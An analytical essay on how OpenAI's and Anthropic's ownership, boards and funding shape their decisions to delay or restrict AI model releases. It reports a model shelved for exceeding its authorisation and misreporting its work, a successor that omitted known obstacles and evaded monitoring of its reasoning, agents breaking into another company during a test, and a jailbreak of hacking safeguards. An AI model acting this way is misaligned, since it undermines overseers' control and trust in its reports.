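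On 5 May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control and said the nonprofit would control the new PBC. Altman wrote to staff that making OpenAI's services widely available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions, according to the translation in Živě.cz's *Elon Musk se může radovat. OpenAI zůstane neziskovou organizací*.

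OpenAI gave up less than the announcement suggested, because the new plan still removed the caps on investors' profits and created ordinary shares, as the investors had negotiated. The attorneys general cared more about who would appoint the directors. SoftBank completed its investment in December 2025.

### Who got what in October 2025

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025 with a recapitalisation that exchanged the old capped claims for shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. At the company's valuation of $500 billion, the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

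Under its old agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft could veto a change of structure, so OpenAI needed its consent. To get it, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. The nonprofit's board can also no longer declare on its own that OpenAI has reached AGI, because an independent panel must verify the claim. Kantrowitz (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI, The 'Bailout,' and The Likely Path Forward* that the deal let OpenAI sell equity in its for-profit arm and put it on course for a stock market listing.

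The exchange also changed what the nonprofit would gain from success. On David Schizer's estimate of the capped targets ($275 billion, about $6 billion of it for the nonprofit), a payout of $300 billion would have given the nonprofit about $31 billion. A 26% share of the same sum is $78 billion. On a payout of $1 trillion, however, the nonprofit would have received about $731 billion under the caps and only $260 billion as a shareholder. The two arrangements break even at roughly $364 billion. (The comparison ignores the annual increases in the targets, later share sales and the warrant.)

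The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now gains whenever OpenAI's share price rises, and most of its wealth is in the company. If a postponed release lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation's original stake would lose $13 billion in value. Its directors would have that much less to give away, though they would not lose the money personally.

### The Foundation's powers and the safety committee

The attorneys general did not object to the recapitalisation, but they attached conditions. The Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than Delaware's usual balancing rule for PBCs. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

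In the delay model, the safety condition removes the shareholders' losses from the cost of waiting, *C*, but does not reduce that cost to zero. A director can still argue that lost revenue harms the mission, because OpenAI uses revenue to pay for research, and the condition does not specify how much weight to give that argument.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to change its safety measures and can stop a release. The committee at first included Altman, but in September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent body under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Decoder, its other members were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and may attend meetings of the company's board, but he is not a member of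 it.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's remit ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage mental health. He said it could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain protections were in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has ever objected to a release.

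Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the paper on "Ben & Jerry's risk", doubts that the restructuring solved much. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he says the guardians are no more constrained than the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, and could again make a drastic decision that hurts investors and defeats its own purpose. He does not expect this soon, because Altman selected the current board and nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. But he thinks governance has to work for decades, including under future directors who get on less well with management.

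A more immediate problem is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are supervising themselves. Delaware required the Foundation to have at least two directors from outside the company's board within a year, but two is not enough for a majority. If management and the committee disagreed about a model, Kolter would have to persuade people who are also responsible for the company's results.

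Some critics objected that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission statement. Fried considers this minor because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. He is more interested in how OpenAI got its structure, which he thinks nobody ever chose as the best one for the for-profit arm. OpenAI chose to be a nonprofit in 2015 and then made whatever changes its need for money required and its legal position allowed.

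Musk's lawsuit did not undo the restructuring. Gioino reported that a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. The jury judged his complaints about OpenAI's earlier conduct, so the verdict is not evidence of how the Foundation would act in a dispute over a model.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026. Less than a month later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

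OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its written safety policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. An internal advisory group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to the commentator Goryachev, management then decides what to do, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee can overrule management, but it does not have to approve a release in public.

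On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, its first model to do so. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The framework required stronger safeguards before release. Two days later OpenAI began a phased rollout of the model as GPT-6 Astra and claimed that it surpassed Anthropic's best (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

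Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the start of the release. OpenAI restricted access as well as delaying the release. Restricting access costs less than delay because some customers can start paying while others wait. OpenAI's sales surged after the launch, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

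On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. The model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

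The day before its annual developer event, OpenAI announced that it was scrapping Astra 6.1, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for making a decision that would hurt it. He also considered the suspicion that the company was advertising how powerful its models were, but noted that the announcement was a poor way to excite investors, who had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

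But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. Businesses were becoming its most important customers, and a company that lets an AI agent into its systems does not want one that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. GPT-6.1's faults would have harmed customers directly, so OpenAI had more reason to fix them than if they had endangered only other people.

OpenAI's management announced both decisions. Jain's statement about GPT-6.1, as CBS News reported it, mentioned neither the committee nor the Foundation, and Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral". The committee may have reviewed both models and agreed with management, or pressed for those decisions in private, but neither the committee nor the Foundation is on record as ordering the staged release or stopping GPT-6.1. The episode is evidence that OpenAI's managers would give up an important launch in September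 2026, but not that the Foundation could have made them do so.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted. The model had stronger safeguards, but its safety test results were mixed. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

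OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 for two faults, one of which was poor reporting to users. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still have been better than GPT-6.1 at this. An outsider cannot tell whether the model improved enough to meet the September standard or whether OpenAI relaxed the standard after seven weeks without a new flagship.

### The postponed listing

Talk of a listing began within days of the recapitalisation. *OpenAI's Challenge* (Weber, Renbarger and Dotan, 2025) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI might go public in the second half of 2026 and raise $60 billion or more at a valuation of about $1 trillion. In March 2026 a listing was still expected as early as the fourth quarter, according to *‘ChatGPT must be a productivity tool,’ OpenAI CEO tells staff* (Financial Express). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June.

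By then reports had begun to give 2027 as the date for OpenAI to go public. Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier debut because the valuation would have been below the $1 trillion he wanted. In August Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing fast. She added that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

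On 11 September, Altman gave a third reason not to go public. He said it would be an ill-advised moment to do so given "everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to list. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) described this as the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026.

Safety cannot explain why OpenAI chose 2027 for its listing, because the date came first. Stan (2026) made this point in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, while allowing that the safety explanation might also be true. Safety could explain a smaller change. Friar had left open a listing in 2026, and Altman ruled it out three weeks later, after a summer of security incidents that OpenAI would have had to explain to buyers of its shares. Concern about either safety or the share price would have led to the same decision.

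OpenAI could delay listing only as long as private investors kept funding it. In the autumn it sought about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, partly as a cushion in case the 2027 listing slipped, according to TechCentral.ie. It hoped to close the round before Anthropic listed. Brockman, by then in charge of product development as well as president, told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027 and that he had "never felt more confident" (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

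Investors were less confident. OpenAI cut the funding round to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. By early December it had raised only $11 billion of that, according to a report by The Information cited in NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

### Revenue after the shelved release

Reports of OpenAI's revenue in late 2026 appear to conflict, partly because they use different measures. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, while quarterly revenue is what the company took in over three months. The Reuters text in The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* gives one figure of each kind.

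| Reported | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | $50 billion annualised, for September | A person familiar with the matter, to Reuters (The Standard) |
| October 2026 | $10 billion in the third quarter, up about 50% | Wall Street Journal (The Standard) |
| Autumn 2026 | 70% growth in annualised revenue in the third quarter | Brockman, on stage (Perez) |
| November 2026 | Close to $50 billion annualised, at the end of the third quarter | Friar, in an interview (Hindustan Times) |
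| 3 December 2026 | $50 billion annualised, at the end of November | People familiar with the matter, to the Wall Street Journal (Hindustan Times) |
| Early December 2026 | About $35 billion for the whole of 2026 | The Information (NTV) |

These figures are reasonably consistent. Sales grew during the third quarter, so its $10 billion total was less than a quarter of September's annualised $50 billion. If sales then stayed flat at September's rate, the fourth quarter would bring in about $12.5 billion. That leaves $12.5 billion for the first half of the year, which is plausible for a company growing this fast.

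The stall matters more than the discrepancies. OpenAI's November figure was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, which implies an outlook of a little over $60 billion. The Journal's sources blamed a weak reception for GPT-6.2, but OpenAI did not release that model until 17 November, so it cannot explain why sales were flat in October, when GPT-6.1 should have gone on sale. None of the sources linked the shortfall to the shelving of GPT-6.1, and other causes are possible, including competition from Anthropic. If shelving the model caused the whole shortfall, the decision was costing OpenAI about $1 billion a month by the end of November.

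OpenAI was in no immediate danger of running out of money. It reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, and The Information expected it to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. At that rate, its money would last about three years. OpenAI had also told investors that revenue could triple to about $105 billion in 2027. But it had signed about $750 billion of compute commitments running to the end of the decade, which, spread evenly over four years, would cost more than five times its 2026 revenue each year.

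On 3 December, the day the Journal published its report, Brockman sent staff a memo on preparing to operate as a public company. Bloomberg obtained the memo and reported on it the next day. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure, replacing measures such as weekly users, and told staff to plan around six months rather than two years.

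Under discounting, a dollar is worth less the later it arrives. Suppose one project would bring in $100 million in six months and a second would bring in $150 million in two years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, they are worth about $95 million and $124 million today, so the slower project is worth more. At 50% a year, they are worth about $82 million and $67 million, so the faster one is worth more. The published passages of the memo contain no rate, but Brockman's remark that "two years is an eternity in AI" suggests a high one. Long-term safety research, which may never bring in revenue, ranks poorly by this measure whatever the rate.

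Brockman asked staff to accept the pressures of a disciplined business but "resist those which get in the way of the mission", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, which drew on CNBC's copy of the memo. He also argued that revenue pays for the research and computing that make AI cheaper and more widely available. A manager who accepts that argument can treat almost any lost sale, including one caused by longer testing, as a loss to the mission.

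According to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*, Friar said the same day that OpenAI would hold back a model it considered too capable to release yet, and that it had to be able to promise this in person to customers, regulators and governments. She was answering a question about what investors cared about most, and in that setting a reputation for caution helps to sell shares.

The listing could also lead to changes in the agreement that gave the Foundation its powers. Fried predicted in June that if OpenAI's structure prevented it from listing at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement's October 2025 terms. In 2024 and 2025 investors obtained a new structure by making their money conditional on it. Although buyers of listed shares cannot negotiate such conditions individually, they can refuse to pay the price OpenAI wants.

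## Anthropic as a private company, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI changed its structure each time it needed a new kind of investor. Anthropic's founders could choose their company's structure before they had many investors to satisfy, as Jesse Fried told Gioino. They set it up as a public benefit corporation in 2021. In 2023, as the big cloud companies began to invest, they added a trust with the power to appoint directors.

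The seven founders quit OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) attributes the split to disagreements about AI safety. Members of Amodei's team had also complained about how much access Microsoft was getting, but in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the founders left over the Microsoft deal or over selling products. He said they had their own idea of how to build AI cautiously and honestly, and that trying to argue someone else into it was unproductive. By his account, they objected more to how OpenAI's leaders ran the company than to who funded it.

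Anthropic's plan needed a great deal of money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the plan a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic would build frontier models carefully and rivals would copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He says this works better for the leading company, although leading also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic, which was founded to make AI development safer, therefore had a reason to stay at the front apart from any pressure from investors.

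### From sympathetic donors to cloud companies

Anthropic's first backers mostly shared the founders' worries about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on catastrophic risks, led a $124 million round in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a donor to similar causes, led a $580 million round in April 2022. He and his companies supplied about $500 million of it in return for non-voting shares.

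FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Anthropic did not have to repay anything, because FTX had bought shares rather than lent money. But Anthropic had lost its richest sympathetic backer, and about 8% of the company now belonged to a bankruptcy estate that needed cash to pay its creditors. The estate sold to institutional buyers in 2024. Augment puts the proceeds at $884 million, but that figure covers only the first of two sales, which together raised about $1.3 billion.

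By then, most of the money came from companies with their own businesses to promote. Amazon's commitments eventually reached as much as $33 billion, according to Augment. Google promised up to $40 billion more in April 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Microsoft and Nvidia also invested in late 2025, after Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, which relays Reuters and the Financial Times.

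| Investor | Commitment | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $33 billion in total | Part depends on milestones; Amazon holds preferred stock and convertible notes |
| Google | Up to $40 billion on top of earlier investments | $10 billion at once, $30 billion dependent on milestones |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | Followed Anthropic's $30 billion cloud commitment |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion | Announced together with Microsoft's investment |

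None of these companies got control. Court documents that The New York Times obtained in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to a board observer. Amazon had no board seat either. Strategic partners like these held most of the non-voting stock described in Anthropic's prospectus. Venture investors had a more direct say, and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital sat on the board.

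The strategic investors also had influence because they supplied Anthropic's computing, and because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold Claude to their cloud customers. Three-quarters of Google's 2026 commitment depended on milestones. If those milestones include sales or computing use, a long delay to a model could also delay the investment. Anthropic promised to spend six times as much with Microsoft as Microsoft agreed to invest.

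Anthropic had some leverage over Amazon and Google in return. Augment cites a Fortune report that roughly half of the two companies' recent AI profit gains came from marking up the value of their Anthropic shares. If either company had damaged Anthropic in a dispute over safety, it would have hurt its own financial results.

Growth further strengthened the founders' position by letting Anthropic raise the same sum for a smaller share of the company. Observer gives valuations of $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September and $350 billion in November. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The new investors got about 6.7% of the company. At the September valuation, which also included new money, $65 billion would have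 bought more than 35%.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) was Anthropic's attempt to take investors' money without letting them choose most of the directors. John Morley of Yale Law School and two partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini advised the company on the design, so their account, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, defends the design as well as describing it.

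The trust holds Class T shares, a special class with almost no economic value. At first these shares let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three over time or as the company reached fundraising milestones, so raising money could bring the trustees closer to a majority.

Five trustees were to serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first group, and the trustees would then choose their successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. The trustees would get advance notice of certain major decisions and could ask for information, though the company could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. They had no veto over a model, so to stop a release they would have had to elect directors willing to vote against it or replace directors who were not.

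A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change or abolish the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects investors if the trustees misuse their power. The required majority would grow over time, because the company expected its technology to become more dangerous and its commitment to matter more. How much protection such a rule gives depends on who holds the votes. In a hypothetical company with an 80% threshold, founders with 25% of the votes could block a change that all the other shareholders supported.

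Anthropic did not publish the thresholds when it announced the trust. In 2024, critics on an online forum objected that nobody could judge the failsafe without knowing the thresholds, and worried that Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to use it. Google has no votes, which makes this less likely. One of the critics later examined company documents and tentatively concluded that the threshold was reasonable, but still could not work out how many votes each investor had.

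Fried defends the shareholders' power because it restrains the trustees. He told Gioino that trustees who fear removal will back off if investors strongly object, so they can push the company in a direction but "can't go too far". Critics see the same restraint as the trust's main weakness. Fried also says that having to win the trustees' agreement is a drawback in a fast-moving business, and he acknowledges that no serious conflict has yet tested the arrangement.

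The trustees used their power slowly. Two of the original five left, Jason Matheny in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, and outsiders complained that the trust had not replaced them. The trust chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. Under Anthropic's own timetable, it could have chosen a majority of the board from late that year. It added Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025 and the former White House official Chris Liddell in February 2026. Its appointees became a majority, four of seven directors, only in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

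All four have run large organisations or held senior posts in them, but none is an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than for AI safety. Narasimhan, however, comes from an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them.

Most of the decisions that Anthropic's supporters cite as proof of its restraint came before the trustees had chosen a majority of the board, and the earliest came before the trust existed. This limits how far those decisions can be credited to the trust.

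### The first Claude and Mythos Preview

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, several months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It used the model for safety research but did not release it, because it did not want to speed up a race to build more capable systems. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

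Holding back Claude in the summer of 2022 probably cost Anthropic a lot of business. ChatGPT became the name most people associated with AI chatbots, and Claude never caught up with it among consumers. But Anthropic could not have known that summer how big the market would be, and it had no established product or sales to protect. OpenAI had been in a similar position when it held back GPT-2.

Anthropic's funding made it easier to delay releasing Claude. The company had just raised $580 million, mostly from an investor that shared its concerns and had no voting rights. By the time Anthropic released Claude, that investor, FTX, was bankrupt, and ChatGPT had started the race that the delay was supposed to avoid. Either change could have led to the release. In the delay model, ChatGPT's launch reduced the harm that waiting could prevent, and FTX's collapse gave Anthropic more to lose by waiting.

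By the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had customers who would have paid for the model. It nevertheless gave access only to selected organisations that would use it for defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted to let these organisations repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

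Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos Preview to everyone without access, but it could still charge some customers and show what the model could do, as OpenAI could with GPT-6 Astra later that year. Mythos Preview was also expensive to run, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve it to all its customers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, its largest strategic investors, were among the first organisations with access, so they had little reason to complain.

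Anthropic took the same approach with its next generation of models in June 2026, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse and limiting Claude Mythos 5 to approved users. Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Anthropic's handling of the first Claude and Mythos Preview supports this claim, though the company has not said how much it gave up in either case.

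### The Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already had an agreement with the military worth up to $200 million, but refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax the rules, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

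Amodei refused. The department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. The label put far more revenue at risk than losing the contract would, because defence contractors might have had to stop using Claude in their military work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had invested in Anthropic and sold its models, were also defence contractors.

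The dispute was unresolved when Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing in June. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that the dispute might remind investors of the company's legal duty to the public and lead some to pay less for the shares. In August, a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the list of court records in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

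In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg connect the refusal to Anthropic's structure. They argue that OpenAI can justify a military contract as income for its charitable parent, which spends money on causes such as curing diseases. Anthropic's trust receives no profits to give away. The company exists to develop AI safely, so its directors have to justify a contract as serving that purpose.

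They identify a real difference in incentives but do not show that the trust affected this decision. Amodei announced the refusal himself, and in February the trust had not yet appointed a majority of the directors. A chief executive who had the same convictions and controlled an ordinary company could also have refused. The comparison also involves only two companies, which have different leaders.

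The episode is better evidence about investors. Anthropic risked substantial revenue, and some of its biggest backers had military business to protect, but it did not concede. Three months later it raised $65 billion at more than twice its November valuation. Investors may have disliked the dispute, but they did not make their money conditional on ending it. They might have been less patient with a company that had weaker sales.

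### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

The US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch. Anthropic opposed the suspension, so it was not another case of restraint by the company.

A US export control directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

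Researchers at Amazon had described a way to bypass some of the model's safeguards against hacking. With this method, the model found certain software flaws and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Amazon had no vote at Anthropic, but its researchers' report led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's main product. Nothing suggests that Amazon, which also sold the model, wanted that outcome.

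Anthropic disputed the grounds, saying that the flaws shown in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that government bodies, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, hardly any developer could release a frontier model.

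The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier, an AI system that detects requests using the reported method and passes them to an older model. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the method in more than 99% of tests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic also promised to test longer before future releases and to reward people who report jailbreaks.

Anthropic chose the safeguards it had in place at launch, which is evidence of caution. The nineteen-day suspension shows what a government can do, since the directors had no choice but to obey. The trust had appointed a majority of the board by then.

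### The pledge to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's safety framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The first version, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the safeguards for the next level in place before going further. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company acknowledged that this could require a temporary pause in training.

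Anthropic repeated the promise when it revised the policy in October 2024. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

That version also contained an exception, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and created a serious risk to the world, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own model would then add little danger. Anthropic would have to admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

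Anthropic published the third version on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, and dropped the pledge (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy "commits us to more transparency about our plans and our risk considerations" (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, which outside experts are to review. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

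Accounts of the remaining limit differ. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. Mowshowitz thinks the change went further, and that Anthropic was now willing to be the first to cross a threshold unless other developers had firmly committed to holding back.

The roadmap shows how the new promises work. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of matching the combined ability of all participants in its public reward programme to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. It had "moderate confidence" of doing so by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October 2026, three months early. The goal was specific, but missing it would not have stopped a release.

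GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises Anthropic's two main reasons for the rewrite, one of which was a collective action problem. If careful companies paused alone, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The other reason was that declaring a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a motive not to declare it. Evidence about dangerous abilities, especially in biology, was often ambiguous. A manager could then avoid a costly delay by deciding that the model was still below the threshold, which would give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

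Karnofsky (2026), who led work on the change at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepted that people had understood the old policy as Anthropic binding itself in advance. But he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

Critics replied that Anthropic had benefited from the stronger reading. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying that outsiders should hold the company to the RSP as an explicit commitment. Mowshowitz thinks the rewrite broke a promise people had relied on and will make future agreements between developers and governments harder. But he gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule.

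Many critics did not want the old rule back. Oliver Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but he called the old policy "obviously unworkable" in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy and that others should still hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

### Investors, rivals or bad thresholds

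Unworkable thresholds explain part of the change, including its timing, since the rules became harder to apply as models approached the dangerous levels. But Anthropic could have rewritten the thresholds and kept the promise to pause when a model crossed one. It dropped the promise too, so it must have had another reason.

The reason was competition, although Anthropic had faced rivals since it was founded and the 2024 policy already made an exception for them. That exception applied only if another company had crossed a threshold first, which suited Anthropic while it was behind OpenAI. By 2026 Anthropic was among the leaders and could expect to reach some thresholds first, and its own rules would then have required it to stop while others caught up.

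There is little direct evidence that investors asked for the rewrite. Anthropic had closed a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier, so it was not short of cash, and no investor is on record as objecting to the old policy. In the same week, Anthropic risked its government business and some of its investors' goodwill in a dispute over the Pentagon's terms. If it had simply been giving in to financial pressure, it would have been easier to compromise on those terms.

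However, Anthropic's funding could push it to drop the pledge even if investors never asked it to. In 2022, Anthropic could leave Claude unreleased for most of a year and lose only potential sales. By 2026, its valuation depended on rapid growth, it owed cloud companies tens of billions of dollars, and it was trying to raise more money. A pause of the same length would have endangered its growth, its ability to pay those companies, its fundraising, and the leading position on which Amodei's plan depended. Competition therefore best explains why Anthropic dropped the pledge, but its funding had made the pledge far more expensive to keep.

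Without the pledge, Anthropic's managers can still decide to wait. In November 2026 they paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The old policy would have obliged them to pause in certain circumstances. Now they can choose when to start and end a pause.

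## Anthropic's stock market listing

Whether Anthropic's managers keep that freedom depends on who can replace them. Before listing in November 2026, Anthropic rewrote its voting rights so that its seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), created in 2023, would choose the directors between them. Public shareholders would supply most of the new money. Anthropic described the arrangement in a prospectus that it filed on 26 October and amended in November.

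### The five share classes

Two of the five classes entitle their holders to a share of the company's value. The other three carry only votes.

| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Votes | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Full | One per share, but 49.9% in total on general matters | Nothing, while most founders agree |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires | Only matters on which the law gives it a vote |
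| F | Founder LLC, a company the co-founders own (one share) | None | 50.1% on general matters, including directors the trust does not choose | Any general shareholder resolution |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | None | Election and removal of the "Class T directors" | Other shareholders' attempts to replace those directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters | Reportedly breaks ties on some issues |

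Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express, so four of the seven can outvote every other shareholder. If there is no majority among the founders, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as those of public Class A shareholders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. For example, a proposal that Class A holders back by 60 to 40 would also receive 60% of the Class F votes and pass.

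The founders keep this power even if they sell or give away nearly all their shares. Each owns about 243 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A 10% fall in the share price would cost a founder about $2 billion today but $400 million after the gift, so a founder who votes for an expensive delay will personally lose less as they give their shares away.

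Class F disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Even without the founders' bloc, shareholders would need more than one year to replace all the directors they elect.

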